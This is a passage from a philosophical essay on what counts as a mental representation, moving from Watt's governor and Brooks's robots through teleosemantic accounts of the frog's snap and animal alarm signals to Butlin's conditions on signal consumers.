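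Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough for representation, but says the valve's use of the angle supplies what is missing. He treats the lag as misrepresentation, which any theory of representation has to allow. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that an instrument built to detect radiation leaks would represent leaks even if it only ever gave false alarms. He also sees no reason why a thing cannot stand for something it affects, and this seems right. When a navigator marks a ship's position on a chart and steers by the mark, the position changes, but the mark still stands for where the ship is.

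A breakdown also fits Bechtel's description. If the drive between the flywheel and the spindle snaps, the arms drop, the valve opens fully and the engine races. The valve is then in the right position for an engine that has almost stopped, so it is natural to say that the arms misrepresent the speed. But we can also predict the breakdown's effects by setting n to zero in van Gelder's equation, without describing the arms as being in error.

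The philosopher Anthony Chemero pressed this kind of objection in 2000. Even if the arms fit a definition of representation, he argued, the equations already explain how the governor works. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day*, answers with a piece of algebra by Nielsen, who solves van Gelder's equation for the engine's speed:

ω = (1/n) √[(θ″ + (g/l) sin θ + rθ′) / (cos θ sin θ)]

The angle, velocity and acceleration of the arms together give the exact spindle speed, even when the angle alone does not. Just after the worker disconnects the loom, the angle of 48 degrees alone would give a spindle speed of 7 radians per second, but including the acceleration of 7.5 in the formula gives the true speed of 8. Bechtel concludes that the equation describes what the arms represent, so the dynamical and representational explanations do not compete.

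But the valve does not use all this information, because a rigid linkage sets its opening by the arms' angle alone. At 50 degrees the opening is the same whether the arms are rising or falling, although the valve is closing in one case and opening in the other. An engineer with Nielsen's formula could recover the true speed from the arms' motion, but no part of the governor does so. Bechtel's earlier answer, that the arms misrepresent the speed while they lag, therefore fits the machine better.

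Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003), in *Representationalism versus anti-representationalism*, raised the further objection that calling the arms a representation may help a person understand the governor even if the governor itself has no representations. Bechtel replies that representations belong to control systems. A controller can regulate another part of a machine or organism only if it carries information about that part, or about whatever affects it. He adds that the controller's history does not matter, so even one that evolved by chance would contain representations. He therefore doesn't have to find out what each state was selected for, but he loses the usual explanation of why some of a state's effects count as its function.

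Critics also complain that this makes representations far too easy to find. The philosopher William Ramsey gives several examples in a book reviewed in *Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau, 2011). A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and designers include it for that reason, but it does not represent the trigger. Someone may plant a tree for its shade, knowing that the length of the shadow depends on the position of the sun, but still use the shadow only as shade. Ramsey compares loose talk of representation to calling an organ a pump when it only absorbs fluid, which is false because such an organ is a sponge.

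Bechtel can exclude the firing pin, since it doesn't regulate anything. The arms also have a range of angles that correspond to a range of speeds, as Chemero's definition requires. But the rod between the arms and the valve has a range of positions too, and it moves the valve more directly. By Bechtel's reasoning, the rod and every lever along the way represent the engine's speed. He could accept this, but then "represents the speed" would mean little more than "passes on an effect of the speed". The philosopher Patrick Butlin has since proposed a stricter test of what counts as a consumer. Haselager and colleagues, in a passage that Tonneau quotes, found it intolerable that cognitive scientists could reach opposite verdicts on so simple a machine.

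### Body clocks

Bechtel's main example in 2011, the central body clock of mammals, is a control system that makes a better case for representation. The clock is in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small brain structure just above the place where the nerves from the two eyes meet. In outline, its cells produce a protein that gradually shuts down the gene for making it. The protein then breaks down, the gene becomes active again, and the cycle takes about a day. When researchers isolated these cells from mice, the cells' cycles ranged from about 21 to 26 hours. In an intact nucleus, the cells synchronize one another.

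A pathway from the retina connects the clock to the day outside. Light at night makes the cells produce more of the relevant proteins, which shifts the cycle forwards or back. To show that the rest of the body uses the clock, Bechtel cites experiments on rodents. Rats without the nucleus lose their daily rhythms of drinking and movement, and a transplant from another animal restores the rhythm of movement but not the hormonal rhythms. If the donor is a mutant with an unusual cycle length, the recipient follows the donor's cycle, so changing the vehicle changes behaviour to match. Cells in the liver and other organs have their own clocks, and Bechtel compares the central clock to a conductor who keeps independent musicians together.

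Unlike the governor's arms, the body's clock keeps running when it gets no signal from what it tracks. Animals that live without daylight or changes in temperature still wake and feed on a cycle of roughly 24 hours. After a flight from London to Tokyo, a traveller's clock stays close to London time for days. Because the clock has the wrong time, the traveller is both hungry and sleepy at the wrong hours.

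Bechtel's account also excludes most other bodily rhythms, because they carry no information about a cycle outside the body. An internal rhythm represents the time of day only if something synchronizes it with the day and other processes need that information to work properly. The details are incomplete, since rats without the nucleus can learn to anticipate regular mealtimes and so must have at least one other clock.

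### Acting on what is absent

A body clock that runs in darkness is an example of decoupling, the use of an internal state when the thing it stands for is absent or out of causal contact. The philosopher John Haugeland suggested in 1991 that this is what representations are for. A system doesn't need a stand-in for something that is always present, because it can respond to the thing itself. By this test the governor's arms are not representations, since the engine drives them at every moment.

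In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called some problems "representation-hungry". These problems involve either absent things, such as next winter's food supply, or abstract features that things can share without looking or sounding alike. Governors and simple robots face no such problems, so their success doesn't show that animals and people can do without representations.

*Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition* (Keijzer, 2002) describes a toy robot by the scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins that shows how little machinery decoupling takes. The robot travels around a table top and rings a bell when it reaches the edge, although it has no sensor for edges. Its main wheels drive two small wheels that move a piece of sandpaper underneath the robot. The sandpaper has the same shape as the table, and the small wheels' position on it matches the robot's position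 on the table. When a small wheel hits a ridge at the end of the sandpaper, it closes a circuit that rings the bell. If the main wheels slipped on spilt oil, the positions would no longer match, and the robot could drive off the table without ringing the bell.

Keijzer uses the robot to explain what cognitive scientists traditionally want from representations. Their theories have to explain how animals reach their goals when the senses provide too little information. An internal model can guide behaviour in such cases, but a state that merely covaries with something outside cannot. On this view the sandpaper is a representation and the governor's arms are not. Engineers also build such models, called emulators. *Representation II*, a set of lecture slides by Bechtel, classes Watt's governor as feedback control, in which the machine's actual departure from its target drives the correction.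 By contrast, a controller with an emulator can try out actions on it first, much as a resting rat's hippocampus seems to replay routes through a maze.

Decoupling is too strict a test if it requires the represented thing to be absent every time. When someone reaches for a cup in full view, the cup guides the hand throughout, but the visual system can still misrepresent where it is. A more reasonable requirement is that the visual system's state could guide behaviour without input from the cup, for example after the lights go out.

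Being controlled by something absent is not enough for representation either. A circuit breaker stays off after a power surge has passed, but few people would say that it represents the surge. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin (2014) argue that cases involving the absent and the abstract cannot settle the dispute, because whether they require representations depends on whether more basic kinds of cognition do. The sandpaper robot suggests that this goes too far. Unlike the breaker's switch, its sandpaper has differences in position that correspond to differences in position on the table, and the robot relies on this match.

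In *Two threats to representation*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler (2001) looks for the difference between representational and other systems in how they are organised. He starts from the finding that the body and its surroundings often produce flexible behaviour that scientists had credited to representations in the brain. He argues that a neural system counts as representational only if it produces some of this flexibility itself and has two features, which he calls arbitrariness and homuncularity.

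Arbitrariness means that a state does its job because of the information it carries rather than its weight or shape. The color of a traffic light is arbitrary in this sense, since blue could mean "stop" if all drivers learned the new rule, whereas a doorstop has to be heavy. Homuncularity means that the system divides into parts that have their own subtasks and pass information to one another, as in van Gelder's computational governor.

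Watt's governor is hard to classify by the first condition. The arms lift the linkage by force, as a doorstop holds a door, but Watt could have replaced them with anything whose movement followed the engine's speed. Wheeler concedes that a system fails the second condition if the effect of each part varies massively with context and over time, because it would then make no sense to ask what a given part contributes. The governor's parts influence one another all the time, but each keeps the same job. The arms always turn speed into height, and the valve always turns height into a flow of steam. Van Gelder's point about mutual influence therefore does not by itself rule out representations. Whether the effects of a brain's parts vary more than this is an empirical question, and Wheeler discusses the bet that they do not.

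### Brooks's robots

Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks set out to show how much a robot could do without a model of its surroundings. Earlier robots typically built an internal model of a room, planned a route through it and then moved. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors through layers of simple circuits, an approach he summed up as "the world is its own best model". *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes one such robot, Allen. Its bottom layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander around, and the one above that made it explore distant places. A layer could block or replace signals in another, but no part of Allen assembled the sensor readings into a model of the room. If someone moved a chair, Allen had no outdated record to correct, and its sonar would detect the chair in the new place.

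Müller shows that Brooks was less consistent about representation than his slogan suggests. Brooks wrote that each sonar echo in Allen represented a repulsive force. Another of his robots, Toto, built a network of connected places as it wandered, and Brooks said that it had a map and a sense of where it was on the map. He sometimes rejected all representation, and sometimes only explicit or central representation. Müller concludes that his real objection was to central control, in which one part of the system consults a model and directs everything else.

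Müller goes further and argues that traditional AI programs contain no more representations than Allen does. A stored "20" looks more like a representation than the settings of Allen's circuits do because a programmer can read it, but both machines would work the same way if nobody could read either. That is a good reason not to judge by appearances, but it doesn't show that both machines lack representations. If a designer can give an internal state a function, as Müller grants may be true of the metal strip in a thermostat, then the stored number and the sonar signal could both be representations.

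What the robots can do with these states matters more. Allen's sonar signal steers it away from a wall that is there now, while a map like Toto's can include places beyond the range of the robot's sensors. According to a leading AI textbook that Müller cites, robots built on Brooks's approach fail when they have to combine sensor readings over time in complicated ways. They are also hard to adapt to new tasks and to understand once many simple circuits interact. Builders of commercial robots therefore mostly used direct reactions only in the lowest layer. The argument from decoupling predicts the trouble with combining readings, since a robot that only reacts to its current readings cannot use what its sensors no longer pick up.

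### Covariation, selection and content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin drew a much broader conclusion from robots like Allen in their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism*. Enactivists explain the mind through an organism's interactions with its surroundings. In Hutto and Myin's radical version, basic forms of cognition involve no content. They accept that language users have thoughts that can be true or false, and trace this ability to social practices with shared standards for using symbols.

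In *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Raleigh describes the Hard Problem of Content, which radical enactivists think defeats their opponents. Covariation alone leaves no room for error, as tree rings show, so their opponents must explain how a state that covaries with something comes to have content. Many philosophers hold that a state gains content when evolution or learning selects it for what it covaries with. Hutto denies this in the discussion below Piccinini's critical blog post, *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, where he states that covariance is not content, even when combined with selection. In his view, selection can explain why an organism responds to certain things, but it does not make any of the organism's states true or false.

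Cameron Buckner gives the strongest reply in the same discussion, defending Fred Dretske's view that a state has content if learning gave it control over behaviour because of what it covaried with. Before training, some state in the brain of Dretske's lever-pressing rat already covaried with the red light but had no influence on the lever. Training gave control to this state, and not to one that covaried with the cage's temperature, because this state covaried with the light. The explanation uses only covariation and associative learning, so it doesn't assume the content it is meant to explain. If a reflection later triggers the same state, the rat will press the lever and get nothing, and Dretske can say that the state misrepresents the light as being on.

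Hutto suspects that words like "indicate" already assume the content that such accounts are meant to explain. If indicating is only covarying, then selection must supply all of the content, and he denies that it can. Something can fail to perform its function without being false, as a heart does when it stops. But the comparison with hearts seems to favour Dretske. Evolution didn't select hearts for matching anything, whereas the rat's state got its role because it occurred when the light was on. When it occurs without the light, it fails by not matching the world.

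This gives the rat's state a simple kind of correctness, but not everything we expect of a sentence. If two properties always go together by a law of nature, covariation cannot determine which one a state represents. Buckner accepts that a simple concept of a rabbit would then have the same content as a simple concept of undetached rabbit parts, and doubts that psychologists need to distinguish them.

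Hutto and Myin also argue that content plays no causal role, because the physical match between an internal state and the world is enough to explain how the state guides behaviour. Raleigh replies that by similar reasoning chemistry would play no causal role once physics had described the particles, a conclusion that Hutto and Myin do not accept. Raleigh also asks us to suppose that the numerals in an electronic calculator have meaning only because people use them in arithmetic. We would still explain the machine by saying which part subtracts and which part carries the one. So even if content begins with social practices, assigning contents to parts of the brain may still be useful. Raleigh accepts the weaker claim that psychologists needn't always do so.

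The two sides may partly be arguing about a word. Piccinini suggests that if Hutto and Myin reserve "representation" for something like language, scientists can call the internal states they study "schmepresentations" and carry on. In *Much ado about nothing?*, Hutto and Myin reply that the question is substantive once the word is defined. They use it for states that present a thing in one way rather than another. For example, someone can believe something about the morning star without believing it about the evening star, although both are Venus. They claim that a theory without such states can explain the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. That may be true of the rat and its lever, but the rat's state could still be a representation in Dretske's more modest sense.

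The governor's arms don't fully qualify even in that sense. Watt gave them control of the valve because he knew that their angle would follow the engine's speed, whereas no learning process inside the engine played that role. On Buckner's reading of Dretske, the content of an artefact's states depends on the people who interpret it, so the arms would represent the engine's speed for Watt but not for the engine.

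## Hormones, alarm signals and the frog's eye: what producers and consumers add

Philosophers who think that a signal in a frog's brain has content often trace that content to biological function. Their theories are called teleosemantic, and Ruth Millikan's is among the most influential. The signal's content cannot come from an engineer's intentions, as the content of the governor's arms perhaps does, because nobody designed the frog.

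Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, points out that something can fail to be a true representation either by being a false one, like an alarm call when no predator is near, or by not being a representation at all, like a pebble. A theory that describes only how true representations relate to the world cannot distinguish the false call from the pebble, because neither stands in that relation. For Millikan, the false call is still a representation because of its place between two systems that work together.

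### What the producer and the consumer are for

The function of a type of thing, as Millikan defines it in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), is roughly what things of that type have been doing that accounts for their continued reproduction. Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but the pumping explains why there are still hearts. A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. Animals blink whenever something comes close to an eye, and most of these blinks achieve nothing, but the few that keep out grit explain why the reflex survives. (Some philosophers reject this historical account of function, partly because a duplicate person formed by chance would then have no thoughts.)

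A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The beaver that slaps is the producer and the ones that dive are the consumers. The producer's function is to make splashes that match the world according to the rule that a splash at a certain place and time corresponds to danger at that place and time. The consumers' function is to escape danger by diving in response. They can do this in what Millikan calls the Normal way only if the splash matches danger. The Normal way is the way diving worked on the occasions that explain why beavers still do it, which need not be the usual way.

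The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) turns this into a procedure for finding a signal's content. We identify the consumer's function, then look at past occasions when its ancestors' responses to such signals helped them survive or reproduce. The content is whatever the signals had to correspond to for those responses to help. Diving at the sound of a splash may save a beaver from attack if there is danger, but otherwise only wastes energy. So the splash means there is danger here and now.

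The rule has to cover a family of signals. If a beaver splashes somewhere else, the danger has to be somewhere else too. A honeybee's waggle dance can vary in more ways. The direction and length of the dancer's run correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar, and the bees that follow the dance find food only if the correspondence holds.

*Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) cites field research on vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators. When they heard the call for a leopard, they ran up into the trees. The eagle call made them look up, and the snake call made them look at the ground. A call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive. If a monkey gives the eagle call for a falling leaf, the call is false, because looking up would not help the monkeys survive. A call that no other monkey hears is still a representation, because calls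 of its type have the function of changing what other monkeys do.

Millikan applies the same analysis inside an animal, where the producer may be a sensory system and the consumer a motor system. A simple signal can both describe and direct. When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come and eat. The call directs, because its job is to bring the chicks, and it also describes, because it does that job properly only if there is food. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She thinks they are more primitive than beliefs and desires, which an animal has to combine by inference before it can act on them. CHESS's record of the board is closer to a belief in this respect.

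### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks out its tongue at almost any small, dark object that moves across its view. In a pond, most of these objects are insects, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter throws past it. Allen notes in *A Tale of Two Froggies* that philosophers interested in misrepresentation have adopted the frog as their fairy-tale animal. They disagree about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

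If an internal state represents whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, so the state must mean "fly or pellet". If a scrap of black paper triggers it tomorrow, the content grows to include paper. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. It also applies to people. If Joan glimpses a small fox and thinks that it is a cat, her thought should be false, but on this theory it means "cat or small fox" and is true.

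Fodor tried to solve the problem without appealing to functions, using what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes as a theory of asymmetric dependency. Foxes cause Joan's cat thoughts only because cats do, but cats would still cause them if foxes did not, so her thoughts are about cats. Flies trigger the frog's state only because they are small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, the state seems to be about small, dark, moving things, in which case the frog makes no mistake about the pellet.

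On Fred Dretske's account, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. It indicates a condition only if, under suitable background conditions, the condition is certain to hold given the state. A state cannot indicate a condition that does not hold, but it can represent one, because it can have the function of indicating that condition and fail. The function belongs to the producing side because it concerns what the state is supposed to be a sign of, not what another part of the system needs it to match.

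Dretske saw that some ocean bacteria pose a problem for his own proposal. Oxygen harms these bacteria, and they contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so lead them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. This seems to be an example of what Dretske was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake". It is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured the magnets because they led bacteria away from oxygen, but they could do so only by responding to the field.

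A second cue does not remove the difficulty. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by its darkness, an internal state that responded to both cues might represent "magnetic north or darkness". Dretske therefore suggested in 1986 that only a creature able to learn any number of new cues for the same condition has states with definite content. Such a creature has no fixed list of cues that its state could represent instead of the condition. This requirement would deny definite content to much of innate perception, presumably including the frog's state if its triggers are innate. Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

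Millikan looks at what the frog's tongue-flicking system needs in order to feed the frog, which is its function. Flicking their tongues fed past frogs only when there was food in front of them. Neither the light reflected from a fly nor the image on the retina feeds a frog. On her account, the state that triggers the flick therefore means something like "frog food, there, now", and it is false when a pellet causes it.

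This answer makes food part of the content, but it may also include too much else. Frogs also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit from snapping. Millikan's defenders exclude these because they are equally present when the frog isn't signalling food. The absence of infection is harder to exclude. A frog that ate an infected fly might die, so the state might seem to mean "food that is not infected". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of reporting something so specific only if it were sensitive to signs of infection, which it is not.

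The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show that Millikan's theory can assign implausible contents. A mutation lets some kimu detect red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to take them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in a kimu means that there are no snorf this way. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the result and replies that what causes a state is often different from what the state represents, since the frog's eye cannot see nutritional value either.

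Karen Neander developed the producer side of the theory. On her account, a sensory state represents what evolution selected the sensory system to respond to. Evolution selected the frog's visual system for responding to small, dark, moving things. It cannot have selected the system for responding to nutritional value, because the system was never sensitive to that. The system also responds to light from the small, dark, moving things, but only as a means of responding to the things themselves, so the state represents the things, not the light. By the same reasoning, the kimu's state represents red.

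The pellet then causes no error in the frog's vision, though the frog still gets no food. Misrepresentation remains possible, because a frog with damage to a brain structure called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Neander's answer also fits the work of vision scientists, who usually suppose that a visual system represents the surface features of objects first.

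A scientist studying how the frog's eye picks out its targets probably needs Neander's content, and someone explaining why a frog in a tank of pellets is starving needs Millikan's. But it would be awkward for both theories if the content depended on what we wanted to explain. Fodor complained that if we can choose the content by redescribing a function, it is not a natural fact about the frog. Other candidates include "small, dark, moving frog food", and Artiga (2020), in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, proposes that the frog's state means something close to "fly". Dennett sees no harm in leaving the content indeterminate. That seems acceptable for a frog, as long as it does not force us to say the same about Joan and the cat.

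### An alarm that is usually false

Millikan's emphasis on the consumer has a clearer advantage when a signal is unreliable. For example, a small animal might have a predator detector in its brain that sets off an internal alarm 95% of the time when a predator is present and 20% of the time when none is. Suppose also that a predator is present on 5% of occasions.

Predators are present on 500 of 10,000 occasions, and the detector gives an alarm on 475 of those. It also gives 1,900 false alarms on the other 9,500 occasions, so 475 of its 2,375 alarms, or one in five, are true.

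Suppose an animal loses 1 unit by fleeing, because it misses feeding time, and 100 units if it is caught. For simplicity, suppose also that fleeing always works and that a predator, if present, always catches an animal that stays. When the alarm sounds, an animal that stays loses 0.2 × 100 = 20 units on average, while one that flees loses 1. When the alarm is silent, the chance of a predator is only 25 in 7,625, or about 0.3%, so an animal that stays loses about 0.33 units on average, which is less than the 1 it would lose by fleeing. The animal therefore does best to flee whenever the alarm sounds and stay whenever it doesn't.

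We can compare this jumpy detector with a cautious one, which notices only half of the predators but never gives a false alarm:

| What the animals do | Times they flee | Captures | Total cost over 10,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 0 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Always flee | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Flee when the jumpy detector sounds | 2,375 | 25 | 4,875 |
| Flee when the cautious detector sounds | 250 | 250 | 25,250 |

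The cautious detector's alarms are always true, and it carries slightly more information about predators, 0.12 bits per occasion against 0.09. But it is useless to these animals, because they would do best to flee whether it sounds or not. When it is silent, there is still about a 2.6% chance of a predator, so the average loss is 2.6 from staying and 1 from fleeing. A signal's value to its consumer therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a measure of information leaves out.

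Fleeing helped these animals' ancestors only when there was a predator, and those occasions explain why animals still flee at the alarm. On Millikan's theory, the alarm therefore means "predator", although it is false four times out of five. Dretske's definition has trouble with this signal because the alarm does not make a predator certain and so does not indicate one, unless background conditions count as suitable only when they rule out false alarms. Millikan's theory requires only that alarms coincided with predators often enough for the consumers to have benefited.

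On Millikan's theory, an alarm's content depends on what has to hold on the occasions when the response succeeds, and on any particular occasion fleeing is worthwhile only if a predator is actually there. This counts against reading the alarm as "there is a one-in-five chance of a predator", even though that reading would make it true nearly every time. The odds explain only why fleeing benefits the animal on average. The probabilistic reading would be more plausible if the detector gave stronger alarms for stronger evidence, and the animal crept away in response to weak alarms and ran in response to strong ones. We have little reason to put a probability into the content of an alarm that is simply on or off and always leads to flight.

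### Sparks, hormones and folding leaves

Millikan's conditions exclude dark clouds as representations of rain. Animals may take shelter when they see the clouds, but nothing has the function of producing clouds to match coming rain. The conditions also exclude the contraction of a biceps. It moves the forearm, but the bones are not consumers because they do not have the function of behaving differently in response. Patrick Butlin and others object that the conditions still admit far too much.

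Butlin's simplest example is a flintlock pistol. Its trigger, flint and steel have the function of making a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and its powder has the function of exploding when the spark touches it. So the spark has a producer and a consumer, but it would be odd to say that it represents the trigger as pulled, or instructs the powder to explode. The spark resembles the firing pin that Ramsey used against Bechtel's account of the governor. Millikan might exclude the pistol because it isn't alive, but living things provide similar cases.

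The hormone vasopressin controls how much water the body keeps. When the blood becomes too concentrated, a brain region called the hypothalamus causes vasopressin to be released, and the kidneys return more water to the blood. For the sake of argument, Butlin assumes that only one kind of stimulus triggers the release and that only vasopressin makes the kidneys respond this way. The hormone then has a producer, the hypothalamus, and a consumer, the kidneys, whose response is useful only when the blood is too concentrated. On Millikan's theory, vasopressin therefore represents that the blood is too concentrated.

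A silk tree folds its leaves at night and opens them by day. A chemical called leaf-closing factor acts on potassium channels in the joint at the base of each leaf. Potassium ions cross the walls of the joint's cells, water follows, and the cells swell or shrink, which moves the leaf. The tree's internal clock, rather than light, controls the amount of the chemical. So the process does not depend on sunlight from moment to moment, and it resembles the body clock that Bechtel took to represent the time of day. But Butlin doubts that the chemical represents anything.

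Calling vasopressin a representation sounds strange, and Butlin argues that it also adds nothing to the explanation. We could describe vasopressin as a signal that represents the blood as too concentrated and directs the kidneys to respond. But we would explain just as much by saying that concentrated blood causes its release, that it causes the kidneys to save water, and that evolution selected the mechanism for this effect. The same is true of failures. If the body releases vasopressin when the blood is already dilute, the kidneys retain water that they should let go. We can call this misrepresentation, but a doctor would learn as much from "release at the wrong time".

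The philosopher Tyler Burge made this kind of objection in 2010 against Millikan, Dretske and others who define representation in terms of correlation and function. He thinks we should attribute representations only where doing so adds to the explanation, as it does in psychology. These theories attribute representations to plants and bacteria, where Burge thinks doing so adds nothing. He concluded that we should treat representation as a basic psychological kind and stop trying to define it in simpler terms.

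Some philosophers accept what Burge considers absurd. Millikan counted adrenalin in the bloodstream as a signal of circumstances that call for sudden exertion. In *Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga defends the liberal view that many simple organisms have full-blown representations. His examples include the states that make a Venus flytrap close when an insect touches the hairs on its leaves, and those that lead some mosquitoes to human sweat. These states are detectors, which a specific stimulus reliably triggers and which cause a specific effect. Artiga (2024) adds that liberals count the firing patterns of light-sensitive cells in the eye as representations. Artiga thinks Burge begs the question by assuming that representations explain nothing in simple organisms.

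Peter Schulte's reply to Artiga, *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, distinguishes two arguments. The first is that a causal explanation of the flytrap excludes an explanation in terms of representations. That argument would also rule out explaining what people do in terms of representations, since there is presumably a causal explanation of all of that too. The second is that liberals must say what we learn by calling the flytrap's state a representation, and Schulte finds no adequate answer in Artiga's defence. This seems the fairer challenge, though it doesn't prove that the flytrap has no representations. Butlin allows that there may be a broad natural category that includes vasopressin, but he expects a narrower one to be more useful in explaining behaviour.

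Even if leaf-closing factor is not a representation, the tree may still represent nightfall in a looser sense. The tree has mechanisms for folding its leaves at night, and it would be faulty if it folded them at noon. In that respect it is like Smith's arithmetic unit.

### Many cues for one condition

One way to make the theory stricter is to demand more of the producer. Kim Sterelny suggested this in 1995, Burge made it central to his account of perception, and Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, used it to defend teleosemantics against Burge. On Schulte's version, the producer of a sensory representation must have the function of responding to some condition in the world, and must do so through a range of different stimuli at the sense organs, each of which indicates that condition.

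Human vision does this when it keeps track of an object's size. As a friend walks away, their image on your retina shrinks, but they don't seem to shrink. The visual system takes account of distance, so many different retinal images can lead to the same perceived height. Psychologists call this a perceptual constancy. Other constancies keep an object's apparent colour steady as the light changes, or its apparent shape steady as the viewer moves.

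This also answers the demand for an explanatory benefit. The piping plover, a shorebird, puts on a distraction display when it sees a predator. An explanation that lists the exact pattern of light reaching the bird's eyes leaves out that it would have done the same if the predator had come from the left, or under a cloudier sky. "It saw a predator" covers all these cases, and so identifies what mattered. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit distinguished explanations that follow the actual sequence of events from those that identify what would have led to the same result by other routes. Butlin assumes that vasopressin has just one trigger, so calling it a representation gives no explanation of the second type.

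In actual physiology, a large fall in blood pressure also triggers the release of vasopressin, and both triggers can be signs that the body is short of water. Whether the hormone meets Schulte's condition depends on how wide a range of stimuli he requires, and on whether evolution selected the release as a response to water shortage or to two separate problems.

Dretske's worry about cues also applies here. A state with 50 possible triggers might represent the predator, or it might represent "stimulus 1 or stimulus 2 or ... stimulus 50". Constancies do not obviously rule out the second option. Neander's appeal to means and ends would help, since evolution favoured responses to those stimuli as a way of responding to predators. However, critics have questioned whether this appeal fits with the rest of her theory.

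Butlin objects that the condition on producers excludes some genuine representations. When honeybees detect a flower's scent in the hive, they may fly to where they have found such flowers before. Butlin assumes that only one kind of stimulus, a particular mixture of chemicals at the antennae, produces the bee's internal state for a given flower, such as chrysanthemum. The state therefore fails Schulte's test. But the scent alone does not explain the flight, because the bee must also remember where chrysanthemums grow. It can also make the same flight for other reasons, and rewards can change what it does. If we say that the bee represents the scent, we correctly suggest that it combines this state with others to choose a destination.

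How many cues an animal needs depends on how easy the condition is to detect and has little to do with how cleverly the animal uses the result. Burge might deny that the bee's state is a representation, since he argues that states of smell usually are not. But the bee's use of the scent is much more like the use of a belief than anything the kidneys do.

### Consumers that do something themselves

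Butlin proposes a condition on consumers instead. In some ant species, an alarm chemical makes ants rush towards its source. This reaction is fixed, but Butlin thinks the chemical is still a representation, because the ants are capable of many behaviours and respond to it with one of them. The powder in the pistol, by contrast, is passive. Butlin tries out three conditions to make this difference precise.

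The one-many condition requires that the consumer be able, as part of its function, to behave in more than one way when the signal occurs. Malfunctions are excluded because almost anything can go wrong in more than one way. But if silk trees evolved a second chemical that blocked the potassium channels, so that their leaves sometimes stayed open despite plenty of leaf-closing factor, the leaf joint would meet the condition. Yet it would be no more active than before, and leaf-closing factor would still close the leaves by the same process.

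The many-one condition requires that the consumer can produce the same behaviour without the signal. Butlin applies it to basic movements. Ants may have no other reason to perform the whole alarm response, but they turn and run for many reasons. This condition looks more promising, because a system with several ways of starting an action must be able to perform it without any one of them. But if a second organ also detected concentrated blood and released a similar hormone, the kidneys could save water without vasopressin. They would then meet the condition, although vasopressin itself would work just as it does now. Doctors already use synthetic versions of the hormone that have this effect.

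In both cases, the signal's action on the consumer is part of how the behaviour comes about, whereas Butlin wants the process that generates a behaviour to be separate from the process that makes it happen at the right time. He defines the minimal sensitive mechanism for a signal as the smallest mechanism with the function of behaving differently when that signal occurs. The minimal generative mechanism for a behaviour is the smallest mechanism with the function of producing it. Under his separate mechanisms condition, a signal with a producer and a consumer is a representation if its minimal sensitive mechanism is separate from the minimal generative mechanism for at least one behaviour it causes. Two mechanisms are separate if neither is part of the other, though they may share some parts.

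| Signal | Smallest mechanism sensitive to it | Smallest mechanism that generates the behaviour | Separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark in a flintlock | The powder | The powder | No |
| Vasopressin | Receptors in the kidneys | The kidneys' machinery for saving water, including the receptors | No |
| Leaf-closing factor | Potassium channels in the leaf joint | The whole leaf joint, including the channels | No |
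| Ants' alarm chemical | The system that detects it and triggers movement | The ant's motor system | Yes |

Ants turn and run in response to many other stimuli, which is the main evidence that they have machinery for running that does not depend on the alarm chemical. We can explain how an ant's legs move without mentioning the chemical, and then use the chemical to explain why it runs now and in this direction. Butlin thinks representations are particularly useful for explaining this kind of coordination. The honeybee meets the condition too, because its motor system is separate from the systems that respond to the scent.

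As Butlin words it, however, the condition may still be too easy to meet. In a real flintlock, the spark usually lights a little powder in a pan outside the barrel, and the flash passes through a small hole to the main charge inside. The powder in the pan is sensitive to the spark, the charge fires the ball, and neither is part of the other, so the spark seems to meet the condition after all. Watt's governor might meet it in the same way, since the rod that responds to the arms' angle is arguably separate from the valve that changes the flow of steam.

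Butlin could reply that the pan and the charge are one mechanism, but he would need a reason that did not also make an ant's detectors and legs one mechanism. He might do better to combine his condition with the many-one condition he rejected. The charge's only function is to explode when the flash reaches it, while an ant's legs respond to many things besides the alarm. Requiring both separate mechanisms and a consumer whose behaviour has other uses would exclude the spark and the governor. It would also exclude the imaginary kidneys with two hormones, because the receptors would still be part of the machinery that saves water.

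Butlin offers his condition as sufficient for representation, not as necessary. A state that fails it might still qualify because of how the animal produces it, as in Schulte's account. Butlin therefore leaves open the possibility of two kinds of representation, one that depends on sophisticated producers and another that depends on active consumers. The condition also doesn't determine what a signal represents, so it doesn't settle whether the frog's state is about food or small dark things.

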